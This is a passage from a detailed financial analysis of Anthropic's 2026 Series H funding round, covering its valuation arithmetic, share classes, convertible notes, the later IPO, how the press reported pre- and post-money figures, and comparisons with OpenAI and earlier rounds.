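Anthropic's arrangement with the chip company Broadcom is even more circular, but it is not part of the Series H. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for chips. Rijo reports that the contract forbids paying out any of the $42 billion in cash. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. Broadcom is letting its customer pay later, whereas Amazon's $5 billion in the Series H bought shares.

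The hyperscalers' $15 billion makes up 23% of the $65 billion. The share from all companies that stand to gain from sales of the computing equipment Anthropic uses is somewhat higher, because Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested, but how much they contributed is unknown.

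## Did the valuation rise along with the size of the round?

The valuation rose only by the extra $35 billion raised. Investors valued the company at about $900 billion before the new money, both in mid-May and when Anthropic announced the round on May 28. Adding the $65 billion raised gives the announced valuation of $965 billion. A $30 billion round on the same terms would have given $930 billion.

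The valuation had risen earlier, in April, when the offers Bloomberg reported went from about $800 billion to more than $900 billion. After that, the round grew much larger but the valuation hardly changed.

### How the figures fit together

The table uses the same pre-money valuation for three round sizes: the $30 billion the Financial Times reported, the $50 billion at the top of the early range, and the $65 billion Anthropic announced.

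| | $30 billion | $50 billion | $65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $900 billion | $900 billion | $900 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $930 billion | $950 billion | $965 billion |
| New investors' share | 3.2% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| Existing owners' share | 96.8% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| Value of existing owners' shares | $900 billion | $900 billion | $900 billion |

The $950 billion in the middle column is the post-money figure that The New York Times reported.

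Anthropic published only the post-money valuation in its May announcement. Unnamed sources had given the pre-money valuation as $900 billion two weeks earlier, and subtracting the $65 billion raised from the published figure gives the same number. If investors had bid the price up by 10% after mid-May, the post-money valuation would have been $1,055 billion. If Anthropic had held the post-money valuation at $930 billion while taking more money, the pre-money valuation would have dropped to $865 billion, and the share price by about 4%.

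The match may not be exact. Bloomberg's sources said "more than" $900 billion, whereas the subtraction gives exactly $900 billion. Rounding could explain this, and so could the hyperscalers' money, because the subtraction is only correct if the whole $65 billion bought new shares in this round. If the total included $10 billion that Google had already paid for shares at the February price, the pre-money valuation was $910 billion, because those shares existed before the round began. That would fit Bloomberg's wording slightly better, but the difference is only about 1%.

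### What the existing owners gave up

At an unchanged share price, raising $65 billion took about 2.2 times as many new shares as raising $30 billion would have. The new investors' stake grew slightly less, from 3.2% to 6.7%, because the additional shares also increased the total number of shares.

The existing owners gave up about twice as much of the company as they would have in a $30 billion round, but their shares were worth the same on paper. Someone with 1% of Anthropic before the round had a stake worth $9 billion. It would still have been worth $9 billion after a $30 billion round, as 0.968% of a $930 billion company, and it was worth $9 billion after the $65 billion round, as 0.933% of a $965 billion company.

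The larger round costs existing shareholders more only if Anthropic later becomes more valuable. For each $100 billion that the company gained in value after the round, the new investors would receive $6.7 billion rather than $3.2 billion. But they would also bear more of any loss, and Anthropic had another $35 billion to spend on computing and research that might raise its value.

To raise $65 billion by selling only 3.2% of the company, Anthropic would have needed a post-money valuation of about $2 trillion. It still sold a smaller share in May than in February, when the Series G investors paid $30 billion for about 7.9%. The share was smaller because the pre-money valuation had grown more than two and a half times between the rounds, while the amount raised had slightly more than doubled.

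Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a marketplace for private shares, lists some Series H shares at far lower prices than the rest, so holders of Series H shares probably own more of the company than the 6.7% given by simple division.

### How the press worded the valuation

Before a round closes, nobody knows the final amount, so reporters can often give only a pre-money valuation. Once it closes, the company usually announces the post-money valuation, which is higher. The reported valuation can therefore rise between the first report and the announcement even if the share price hasn't.

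Between February and May, Bloomberg switched from reporting Anthropic's post-money valuation to reporting its pre-money valuation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) reported the Series G valuation as "including the money raised". The May article, carried by Bloomberg Law, gave more than $900 billion, "not including the investment". Both articles were clear about the difference, but their headlines used only the word "Value". A reader who compared the headlines would conclude that the valuation had grown about 2.4 times, but the pre-money valuation had grown about 2.6 times, from $350 billion to $900 billion.

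The Financial Times described its $900 billion figure as pre-money, according to Quartz. Many others, including Transformer and Chandra's newsletter, wrote that Anthropic was raising $30 billion "at a $900 billion valuation" without saying whether that was pre-money or post-money. A reader who took the figure as post-money would wrongly conclude that investors had first valued the existing company at $870 billion and then raised the price by about 3% in the final terms.

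Techzine's *Anthropic raises $65B, nears trillion-dollar valuation* made a similar mistake after the announcement. It compared the $965 billion valuation with the earlier $900 billion and said the final number "turned out to be higher than early reports suggested". That is true of the amount raised, but the two valuations differ only by the $65 billion in new cash, so the comparison makes it look as if investors valued the company 7% more highly.

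Some outlets labelled the new valuation correctly but compared it with the wrong earlier one. Invezz's *Anthropic surpasses OpenAI in value as $900B round nears close* (2026) said that the $900 billion was the value "before the new money is added". Two paragraphs later, it said that the company "was valued at $380 billion only three months ago", a figure that includes the Series G money. This error understates Anthropic's growth since February, whereas Techzine's comparison suggests growth in May that didn't occur.

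Quartz gave two different valuations for the Series G within two weeks. In mid-May it compared the new round's $900 billion with $350 billion for the February round, and both figures are pre-money. In its report on the final announcement, it compared $965 billion with $380 billion, and both of those are post-money. Both comparisons are correct, but Quartz didn't explain in either article which kind of valuation its February figure was, so someone who read both could think one was wrong.

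Anthropic's valuation in May was about 2.6 times its February valuation pre-money, and about 2.5 times post-money. Comparing February's pre-money $350 billion with May's post-money $965 billion would overstate the increase, at almost 2.8 times, because it mixes the two measures.

### Did Anthropic overtake OpenAI?

Anthropic received a higher valuation in its latest funding round than OpenAI did in its own. On March 31, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a round with $122 billion of committed capital at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Its pre-money valuation was therefore $730 billion.

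OpenAI had published that pre-money figure itself. On February 27, its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from Amazon, NVIDIA and the Japanese investment group SoftBank at a $730 billion pre-money valuation, and said that more investors would probably join. The post-money valuation would then have been $840 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026) noted the additional $12 billion, which accounts for the whole increase to $852 billion. OpenAI's round therefore grew at an unchanged pre-money valuation, as Anthropic's did two months later, but by 11% rather than 117%.

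| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, May 2026 | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $730 billion | $900 billion | $170 billion (23%) |
| Amount raised | $122 billion | $65 billion | – |
| Post-money valuation | $852 billion | $965 billion | $113 billion (13%) |
| New investors' share | 14.3% | 6.7% | – |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is smaller post-money because OpenAI raised $57 billion more. The pre-money figures exclude that cash, so they are the better guide to how investors valued the two businesses.

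The comparisons in mid-May mixed two kinds of valuation. Quartz and Invezz both compared Anthropic's $900 billion valuation, which excluded its new money, with OpenAI's $852 billion, which included its new money. That gave Anthropic a lead of $48 billion, or about 6%. Anthropic is ahead even in this comparison, the least favourable to it, so the articles ranked the two companies correctly but understated the gap.

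The two totals also included different kinds of commitments. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that money, OpenAI's post-money valuation would be $817 billion. Excluding all $15 billion of the hyperscalers' earlier commitments would reduce Anthropic's valuation to $950 billion, which is still higher than OpenAI's full $852 billion.

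The time between the two rounds is a more serious weakness. Investors had agreed OpenAI's price by late February, and Anthropic's terms date from mid-May. Anthropic's own pre-money valuation had gone from $350 billion to $900 billion in about three months, so a price from February was a poor guide to what investors would have paid for OpenAI in May. The evidence supports the claim that Anthropic's valuation in its latest round was higher than OpenAI's in its own, but it is weaker support for saying Anthropic was worth more on May 28, because nobody was setting a new price for OpenAI that day.

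Still, many of the same investors backed both companies. Altimeter, Dragoneer and Sequoia, three of the four firms that led the Series H, also took part in OpenAI's March round. So did about nine of the other investors that Anthropic named, among them Coatue, Fidelity and Temasek, as well as Amazon. Anthropic's higher valuation therefore had support from investors who had also backed OpenAI, though these firms had a reason to want both valuations to look good, since they owned shares in both companies.

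Revenue gives some independent support for valuing Anthropic above OpenAI. OpenAI reported in March that it was earning $2 billion a month, or about $24 billion a year at that pace, while Anthropic's run-rate revenue passed $47 billion in May. Investors paid less relative to revenue for Anthropic, whose pre-money valuation was about 19 times its annualised revenue, compared with about 30 times for OpenAI. The real difference may be smaller, because the revenue figures are two months apart and, as Quartz pointed out, the companies use different accounting methods.

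In December 2026 Anthropic was still ahead of OpenAI, but the comparison had become less even because Anthropic's valuation came from a completed share sale and OpenAI's was a fundraising target. Anthropic's November listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking a $1.25 trillion valuation in private fundraising, a target it had already reduced, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argued that if OpenAI went public, its valuation would most likely fall far short of that target.

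Neither article labels OpenAI's $1.25 trillion target as pre-money or post-money. If Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation includes the newly sold shares, as stock-market valuations normally do, subtracting the $119.5 billion raised leaves about $1.38 trillion, still above OpenAI's target. If that target is pre-money, OpenAI would have to raise $250 billion, more than twice its March total, to reach $1.5 trillion post-money.

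## What do share prices and later filings show?

Investors who put new money into the Series H paid $589.01 per share, according to Forge, a marketplace for private shares. Forge also lists 163 million Series H shares at $20.93 or $50.48, which probably came from earlier loans to Anthropic that converted into shares. These shares account for about $5.5 billion of the $65 billion. If so, the round raised at most $59.5 billion in cash, still nearly twice the $30 billion reported in mid-May.

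### Four classes of Series H shares

Forge divides the round into four classes. The last column, which this report adds to Forge's data, values every share at the price the new investors paid.

| Class | Shares | Price per share | Amount | Value at $589.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1 | 70.1 million | $589.01 | $41.29 billion | $41.3 billion |
| H-2 | 30.9 million | $589.01 | $18.20 billion | $18.2 billion |
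| H-3 | 92.8 million | $20.93 | $1.94 billion | $54.6 billion |
| H-4 | 70.7 million | $50.48 | $3.57 billion | $41.6 billion |
| Total | 264.4 million | – | $65.0 billion | $155.7 billion |

Multiplying Forge's exact share counts by its prices gives $65.0004 billion, which is within half a million dollars of Anthropic's total. Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so Anthropic's total almost certainly includes the cheap shares, counted at their low prices. The two previous rounds also match. Forge's Series G classes add up to $30.0 billion and its Series F classes to $13.0 billion, the same totals Anthropic announced, and both rounds include some shares at $20.93. The Series E doesn't match, because its classes add up to $4.5 billion and Anthropic announced $3.5 billion.

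Forge estimates valuations from companies' certificates of incorporation, which set out how many shares of each class a company may issue. Its share counts probably come from the same documents. Forge labels these counts "shares outstanding", but a company can authorise shares without issuing them, so some of the Series H shares may not have existed yet in May.

Anthropic published its charter and bylaws with the October prospectus, according to Rijo. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026), explains that Anthropic had amended its charter in September to prepare for the listing, so the published documents may differ from the version Forge used. The financing contracts filed with the prospectus are less helpful for checking the prices, because Anthropic blacked out several of the prices at which notes convert.

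Forge's list also leaves out some money, since it totals $118 billion for all rounds, while Mowshowitz counted $141 billion in the October filing. The difference probably includes the $5 billion in Series G shares that Amazon bought in April, because Forge's Series G classes add up to only the $30 billion announced in February.

The H-1 and H-2 shares cost the same, so they must differ in some other way, most likely voting rights. According to loops, "voting preferred shareholders" elect one of Anthropic's directors, which implies that other preferred shareholders have no vote. Anthropic's common stock is similarly divided into Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and Class N shares, which normally carry none and belong mainly to "strategic business partners".

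### Why were some shares so cheap?

The lead investors paid 28 times as much per share as the holders of H-3 shares. The H-3 holders probably paid less because they had earlier lent Anthropic money through convertible notes with low conversion prices. The prices support this inference, but Forge doesn't describe the lower-priced classes as converted notes.

The $50.48 price is 10% below $56.09, the main price in the Series E of March 2025. Notes often convert at a discount to a funding round's price, and Forge lists other shares at the same 10% discount, such as $27.00 shares beside the $30.00 shares of the Series D and $233.22 shares beside the $259.14 shares of the Series G. The $20.93 price isn't a round percentage below any price on Forge's list. But it has appeared in every round since the Series E, which would make sense if an older contract had fixed it and the lender was converting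 in stages.

Notes would also explain why these shares have separate classes. Forge lists each class with a liquidation preference of one times its price, which is $589.01 per share for H-1. A lender who had paid $20.93 per share would have a claim far larger than the loan if given H-1 shares. With separate classes, the lenders' total claim is the $5.5 billion they lent, rather than $96 billion.

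### Were they Amazon's notes?

Amazon probably held most or all of them. Fortune (2026) reported in June, based on an April company filing, that Amazon had $42.2 billion of Anthropic convertible notes and $32 billion of non-voting preferred stock. Both values reflected the Series G valuation.

At the Series G price of $259.14, notes worth $42.2 billion would convert into about 162.8 million shares. The H-3 and H-4 classes together have 163.4 million. Amazon's $32 billion of preferred stock equals about 123.5 million shares at the same price, and Forge's earlier classes at $20.93 and $50.48 total 125.8 million. The two share counts in each comparison differ by less than 2%.

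The dollar amounts also roughly match. The shares that Forge lists at those two prices, from the Series E to the Series H, cost $8.6 billion in total, and Amazon bought $8 billion of notes between 2023 and 2025. Accrued interest could account for the difference, since it usually converts into shares along with the principal.

However, Forge names Amazon as the only investor in two other classes, at $53.28 and $56.09, which doesn't fit. Including those would put Amazon's preferred stock at about $42 billion rather than $32 billion. Forge also gives the same list of investors for all four Series H classes, so it doesn't identify who held the cheaper ones. The accounting value of a note can differ from the value of the shares it converts into, so the close match in share counts may be partly luck.

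### Is the $5.5 billion part of the $15 billion?

The money Amazon lent Anthropic years earlier through notes could reasonably count toward the hyperscalers' $15 billion of "previously committed" money, but Anthropic didn't mention notes. If the $15 billion includes those loans, the round brought in less new money than if it doesn't.

| | Notes inside the $15 billion | Notes outside the $15 billion |
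|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers, at $589.01 | $9.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Other investors, at $589.01 | $50 billion | $44.5 billion |
| Old notes | $5.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Total | $65 billion | $65 billion |

Anthropic's wording fits the second column better. If the $15 billion had included Amazon's notes, Amazon's share of it would have been about $10.5 billion, including the $5 billion it paid for new shares, but Anthropic mentioned only the $5 billion.

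No source settles which column is right, but Bloomberg's description of Google's contribution favours the first. Subtracting Amazon's $5 billion and the notes from the $15 billion leaves $4.5 billion for Google and any other hyperscaler. Bloomberg's "several billion dollars" fits $4.5 billion better than $10 billion. The lower figure would also mean that Google put in somewhat less than the $5 billion to $10 billion that Anthropic's announcement alone suggests.

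An unofficial web page reported that Google had invested its $10 billion at a $350 billion valuation, which corresponds to the February share price of $259.14. Forge lists no Series H shares at that price, and the four classes it does list account for the whole $65 billion. If Forge's list is right, any shares Google bought at the February price were not part of the Series H.

### From the share price to the valuation

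Dividing the $965 billion valuation by $589.01 gives about 1.64 billion fully diluted shares. The same calculation for the Series G, $380 billion divided by $259.14, gives about 1.47 billion.

The share price rose 2.27 times between February and May, while the post-money valuation rose 2.54 times. The valuation rose more because the number of shares grew by about 12%, or 172 million. Someone who bought in February made a paper gain of 127%, less than the 154% increase in valuation, because part of that increase belonged to people who had put in more money since then.

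The two full-price classes account for 101 million of the 172 million additional shares. Amazon's $5 billion of Series G shares would add about 19 million at the February price, and Google's $10 billion would add another 39 million if Google paid that price. That leaves about 13 million for everything else, such as employee stock.

That increase is too small to include all 163 million cheap shares, so the February count must already have included at least 92 million of them, and probably nearly all. Fully diluted counts normally include unconverted notes.

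The old notes also affect the usual formula for the post-money valuation, which is exact only if every dollar raised buys new shares at the round's price. For example, a company with 8 million shares might sell 2 million more at $10 each, raising $20 million. If an old $1 million loan also converts at $1 per share, it produces another 1 million shares. The company then has 11 million shares, worth $110 million at $10 each, and announces that it has raised $21 million.

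If the pre-money valuation leaves out the lender's shares, it is $80 million. Adding $21 million gives $101 million, which is $9 million too low because the formula counts the lender's shares at $1 instead of $10. If the pre-money valuation includes them, it is $90 million, and adding $21 million gives $111 million, which is $1 million too high because the formula counts the loan twice.

The table applies both methods to the Series H.

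| | Noteholders' shares counted before the round | Noteholders' shares not counted before the round |
|---|---|---|
| Shares before the round | 1,537 million | 1,374 million |
| Pre-money valuation at $589.01 per share | $905.5 billion | $809 billion |
| New shares sold at $589.01 | $59.5 billion | $59.5 billion |
| Value added by noteholders' shares | none | $96 billion |
| Actual post-money valuation | $965 billion | $965 billion |
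| Result of adding $65 billion to the pre-money valuation | $970.5 billion | $874 billion |

The unnamed sources' figure of about $900 billion fits only the first method. Subtracting only the $59.5 billion paid at the full price gives $905.5 billion, which may be another reason Bloomberg's sources said "more than" $900 billion.

By this count, the investors who paid $589.01 per share received about 6.2% of the company, slightly less than the 6.7% that simple division gives. The cheaper shares make up another 10%, which would bring all Series H shares to about 16% of Anthropic. If the earlier count already included the cheaper shares, they didn't dilute the existing owners any further.

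### Notes and the $80.7 billion loss

Convertible notes also caused most of the loss in Anthropic's prospectus. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company lost $80.7 billion in the first six months of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was "non-cash fair-value charges". Mowshowitz attributes the loss to revaluing notes when the stock went up.

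When a company owes a noteholder shares, its debt grows with the share price. Suppose a lender has paid $50.48 for the right to one share. If the share price rises from $259.14 to $589.01, the value of what the company owes rises by about $330. The company records that increase as a loss, although no cash leaves it. Once the lender takes the share, the debt is gone, and further price rises cause no more losses on that note.

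The $72.4 billion charge is about the right size for the notes behind the H-3 and H-4 shares. Divided by 163.4 million shares, it comes to $443 per share, close to the $448 rise in Anthropic's share price since the Series F in September 2025, from $140.97 to $589.01. The comparison is inexact because the charge covers only the first half of 2026 and may include other notes and rights. If the notes had started the year at the Series G price, the increase to $589.01 would explain only about $54 billion of the charge.

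Mowshowitz attributes the whole $80.7 billion loss to revaluation, but the fair-value charges don't account for about $8.3 billion of it. His main point still holds. Anthropic's cash flow was positive over those six months, so the loss doesn't mean that the company had used up more than the entire Series H.

He also writes that the notes are "already de facto converted", which leaves open whether the lenders had formally exchanged them for shares. Amazon's accounts suggest it may not have exchanged its notes by the end of June. If the share price rose from $259.14 to $589.01, the preferred shares Amazon held in March and the Series G shares it bought in April would together have gained about $47 billion. Amazon recorded an increase of about $50.5 billion on its preferred stock in the second quarter, as quoted by AllMind.

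That is close enough to support Forge's price for the Series H. The adjustment probably doesn't include a gain on the notes, since revaluing another 163 million shares would have roughly doubled it. Either Amazon had not yet converted the notes into shares, or it recorded the gain on them elsewhere.

### The November share sale

Anthropic went public six months after the Series H. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, gave a planned price of $70 to $78 per share. The next day the company set the price at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Inquisitr describes that valuation as fully diluted, so it is comparable with the $965 billion.

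Anthropic split its stock between the dates of the $589.01 and $83 prices, so comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that the Series H investors had lost 86% of their money. Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), a short item from a Chinese newswire, reports a 10-for-1 split on September 17. Each existing share became ten new shares, each worth a tenth as much.

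Eastmoney mentions only Class A and Class N common stock, not preferred shares. Normally a split of the common stock also changes the conversion terms, so each preferred share converts into ten common shares instead of one. The valuations support this, since $1.5 trillion at $83 per share corresponds to about 18 billion shares, roughly 11 times the 1.64 billion in May. A tenfold split explains nearly all of that increase, but only if it also applied to the preferred shares.

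The table adjusts the earlier prices for the split. The private-round prices come from Forge, and each share count is the valuation divided by the adjusted price.

| | Original price | Adjusted price | Post-money valuation | Fully diluted shares, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $56.09 | $5.61 | $61.5 billion | 11.0 billion |
| Series F, September 2025 | $140.97 | $14.10 | $183 billion | 13.0 billion |
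| Series G, February 2026 | $259.14 | $25.91 | $380 billion | 14.7 billion |
| Series H, May 2026 | $589.01 | $58.90 | $965 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Public offering, November 2026 | $83.00 | $83.00 | about $1.5 trillion | about 18.1 billion |

The listing price was 41% above the Series H price, while the valuation was about 55% higher. As in May, the valuation rose more than the price because there were more shares, many of them sold in the listing itself. An investor who put $2 billion into the Series H, the reported minimum for each lead investor, had shares worth about $2.8 billion at the listing price. The H-3 and H-4 shares, which had cost $5.5 billion, were worth about $136 billion.

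Anthropic planned to sell 801 million shares itself, and existing holders planned to sell another 24 million. If those numbers didn't change when the price went up, Anthropic raised about $66.5 billion before fees, slightly more than the entire Series H. It sold about 4.4% of the company for that sum, compared with about 6.2% for the $59.5 billion that Series H investors paid at the full price.

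## Had earlier rounds also grown between first report and close?

Anthropic's previous three rounds all grew between the first press figure and the announcement. The Series E grew to 1.75 times its first reported size, the Series G tripled, and the Series F grew to between 2.6 and 4.3 times, depending on which end of the first reported range is used. The Series H grew to about 2.2 times the mid-May figure of $30 billion, which is within the range of the earlier rounds. But its growth became public unusually late. In the earlier rounds, the last press report before the announcement was much closer to the final total.

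| Round | First press figure | Later figures | Announced total | Total ÷ first figure | Total ÷ last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E | $2 billion (January 7, 2025) | $3.5 billion (February 24) | $3.5 billion (March 3) | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| Series F | $3–5 billion (July 25, 2025) | up to $10 billion (August 21) | $13 billion (September 2) | 2.6–4.3 | 1.3 |
| Series G | $10 billion (January 7, 2026) | at least $25 billion (January 18), about $20 billion (January 27), $20 billion (February 9) | $30 billion (February 12) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
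| Series H | $50 billion (late April 2026) or $30 billion (mid-May) | more than $30 billion (May 22) | $65 billion (May 28) | 1.3 or 2.2 | at most 2.2 |
| OpenAI | up to $100 billion (December 2025) | $110 billion (February 27, 2026) | $122 billion (March 31) | 1.2 | 1.1 |

### Series E: from $2 billion to $3.5 billion

The Wall Street Journal first reported the Series E in January 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise Funding at $60 Billion Value* (2025) cited two people who said the company was in advanced talks to raise $2 billion at a $60 billion valuation, including the new money. That makes the pre-money valuation $58 billion.

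In late February the Journal reported a total of $3.5 billion. Anthropic had first sought $2 billion and persuaded investors to put in more during the talks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts Different Levels of Reasoning for Claude, Announces $3.5 Billion Fundraise*. A week later Anthropic announced the same total at a post-money valuation of $61.5 billion, so the pre-money valuation was still $58 billion.

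Reuters's *AI startup Anthropic to raise $2 billion at $60 billion valuation* (Tong, Hu and Sriram, 2025) also reported $2 billion of additional money but described the new funding as "$6 billion in total", apparently by including the $4 billion that Amazon promised in November 2024. Using $6 billion as the first figure would make the Series E appear to have shrunk by more than 40%.

It is unclear whether the announced total includes any of Amazon's $4 billion. Amazon had promised the money as convertible notes and paid $1.3 billion of it at the start, and one of Bloomberg's sources thought some of the rest might arrive through the new round. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't name Amazon, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025) treats Amazon's money as a separate deal, along with $1 billion from Google. However, Forge lists only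 $2.89 billion of Series E shares sold at the full price that March. Converted notes could account for the other $0.6 billion of the announced total, but Forge's figures for this round don't add up to that total, so they are weak evidence.

### Series F: from $3 billion to $13 billion

The Series F grew the most. On July 25, 2025, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was in early talks to raise at least $3 billion, and possibly $5 billion, at a valuation above $150 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks $150 Billion Valuation in New Funding Round*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears Funding at $170 Billion Valuation* (2025) gave the same range for the raise but put the valuation at $170 billion.

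The lower figure seems to have been the original plan and not just a cautious minimum, so 4.3 is the better of the two ratios. A person who had spoken to company executives told The Information that Anthropic first sought $3 billion and might take $5 billion because investors were so interested.

By August 21 the figure had reached $10 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise Up to $10 Billion in New Funding* (2025) attributed the increase to strong investor demand and warned that the amount could still change. Twelve days later, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Completes New Funding Round at $183 Billion Value* (2025) called the round "a larger-than-expected haul".

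Subtracting the $13 billion gives a pre-money valuation of $170 billion, the figure Bloomberg had reported when the round was at most $5 billion. The valuation may have risen a little before that, since the Financial Times had earlier reported "more than $150 billion," but that description is also consistent with $170 billion.

None of these reports mentions earlier commitments in the total. The cheap shares on Forge's list, probably converted notes, make up $420 million, or about 3% of the round, too little to affect the comparison.

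### Series G: the Microsoft and NVIDIA money

The Series G is the closest precedent for the Series H, because its total also included money that large technology companies had promised earlier. Microsoft and NVIDIA promised up to $15 billion between them in November 2025, and one person told Bloomberg that the investment would be part of Anthropic's next round (*Microsoft, Nvidia to Invest Up to $15 Billion in Anthropic*, 2025).

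The first reported figure for that round excluded the money the two companies had pledged. On January 7, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* reported talks to raise $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion before the new investment. The Wall Street Journal reported the same sum that day and described it as separate from the pledges, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Double Valuation in New Funding Round*.

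Eleven days later the Financial Times put the round at $25 billion or more. The newspaper had counted as much as $15 billion from Microsoft and NVIDIA on top of the same $10 billion from everyone else, as PYMNTS's *Sequoia Wants In on Anthropic’s $25 Billion Funding Round* explains.

The other investors' share then grew as well. On January 27 the Financial Times reported that venture capitalists and other investors would supply about $20 billion, twice the first target, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026). Anthropic would secure the first $10 billion to $15 billion almost at once and the rest over the following weeks. The same day, CNBC's *Anthropic closes latest funding round above $10 billion and could go higher* said the round had closed at between $10 billion and $15 billion. The two reports agree if CNBC's sources meant only the first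 closing. Sixteen days later, Anthropic announced a total at least twice the top of CNBC's range.

Anthropic announced that the $30 billion included only "a portion" of the Microsoft and NVIDIA money, but gave no amount. It must have been less than the $15 billion promised, so more than $15 billion came from elsewhere. The money from elsewhere includes about $0.8 billion of lower-priced shares on Forge's list, which probably came from notes.

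The ratio of 3.0 therefore exaggerates the growth, because it compares a first figure without the Microsoft and NVIDIA money to a total that includes some of it. Without that money in either figure, the round grew by at least roughly half. If the Financial Times's figure of $20 billion was right, it doubled, and the two companies supplied the remaining $10 billion, two-thirds of what they had promised.

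The same correction lowers the ratio for the Series H to about 1.7, provided the mid-May figure also left out the hyperscalers' money.

### The price stayed put each time

In none of the four rounds did the pre-money valuation clearly change after the press first reported a specific figure, however much the round grew. The table uses those valuations to estimate the percentage of the company that new investors would have received at the first reported size and the percentage they received at the final size. These estimates are approximate because they assume that all the money bought new shares at the round's price.

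| Round | Pre-money valuation | New investors' share at first figure | New investors' share at final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series E | $58 billion | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Series F | $170 billion | 1.7–2.9% | 7.1% |
| Series G | $350 billion | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Series H | $900 billion | 3.2%, from $30 billion | 6.7% |

The first reported figures all imply that Anthropic would sell about 3% of itself or less, but it ended up selling roughly 6% to 8%. The Series H grew by far more dollars than the other rounds, and its extra $35 billion was larger than the whole Series G. But the increase was smaller relative to the company's value than in the Series F or G. The late-April figure of $50 billion would have meant selling 5.3%, which is much closer to what Anthropic usually sold in the end.

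The lead investors also seem to have supplied a similarly small share of each round. In the summer of 2025 ICONIQ was discussing an investment of about $1 billion, according to Bloomberg, which would be 8% of the final Series F. According to PYMNTS, GIC and Coatue were each putting $1.5 billion into the Series G, together 10% of the final total. The reported minimum from the four Series H leads comes to about 12% of that round. These amounts date from before the rounds closed and may have risen.

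### OpenAI's round grew much less

OpenAI's March 2026 round started with a few very large investors. The first press figure came in December 2025. Muppidi and Roof's *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Tens of Billions at Valuation Around $750 Billion* cited people who said the company could raise tens of billions of dollars, and as much as $100 billion. The talks were preliminary.

Amazon had promised $50 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February, and NVIDIA and SoftBank had promised $30 billion each. According to The Next Web, the $12 billion added before the close came from a broader group of investors. Besides the original three, OpenAI named more than twenty firms, including Microsoft and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and said individuals had put in over $3 billion through banks.

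OpenAI's final total was at least 22% above the highest figure in early press reports, but only 11% above the first official figure. OpenAI's round had less room to grow after that announcement because three companies had promised 90% of the final sum before OpenAI published anything. In Anthropic's rounds, the lead investors committed first and supplied a small part of the money, and dozens of other investors supplied most of the rest.

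The conditional $35 billion from Amazon was in both the February and the March totals, so it doesn't explain the growth between them.

### How unusual was the Series H?

One way to forecast the final total in mid-May was to multiply $30 billion by the ratio of final total to first reported figure in each earlier round. This gives a range of about $53 billion to $130 billion, and $65 billion is near the low end of that range.

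The second forecast uses the last press figure before each announcement. The earlier rounds came in at 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 times that figure, which would have put the Series H between $30 billion and $45 billion. This is probably the fairer test, because the $30 billion figure appeared about two weeks before the announcement and the Financial Times described the terms as agreed. The first figures for the earlier rounds appeared five to eight weeks before their announcements, when talks had barely begun or the company was still looking for investors.

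Three days before Anthropic announced a $30 billion Series G, Fernholz (2026), in *Anthropic closes in on $20B round*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the round was in its final stages at $20 billion. Money from Microsoft and NVIDIA could account for the whole $10 billion difference. In the Series H, the $15 billion that hyperscalers had committed earlier covers less than half of the $35 billion increase over the reported target.

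The comparison has serious limits. It covers only five rounds, four by Anthropic and one by a competitor, and Anthropic's four are not independent. They took place within about fifteen months, with many of the same investors, while the company's revenue was growing extremely fast. Bloomberg's source put annual revenue at around $875 million in January 2025, and the company's run rate was above $47 billion by May 2026. The pattern is weak evidence of how a round would develop if growth slowed.

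Early figures can also make growth look larger than it was. A source who says "at least $3 billion" may be describing the smallest round the company would accept, in which case the plan always allowed for a larger total and didn't change. The ratios can't distinguish a plan that grew from a first figure that was only a minimum. They also depend heavily on which report counts as the first, as Reuters's $6 billion and TechCrunch's $50 billion both show.

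Such a table leaves out rounds that failed or whose shortfall was never reported. A company that wanted $10 billion and raised only $6 billion can announce the $6 billion as a success, and reporters may never learn of the original target. A company that raised nothing has no round to announce. Anthropic's record shows that a rising total was normal for Anthropic in this period, but not how often large rounds grow in general.

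## Why did the round end at more than twice the reported size?

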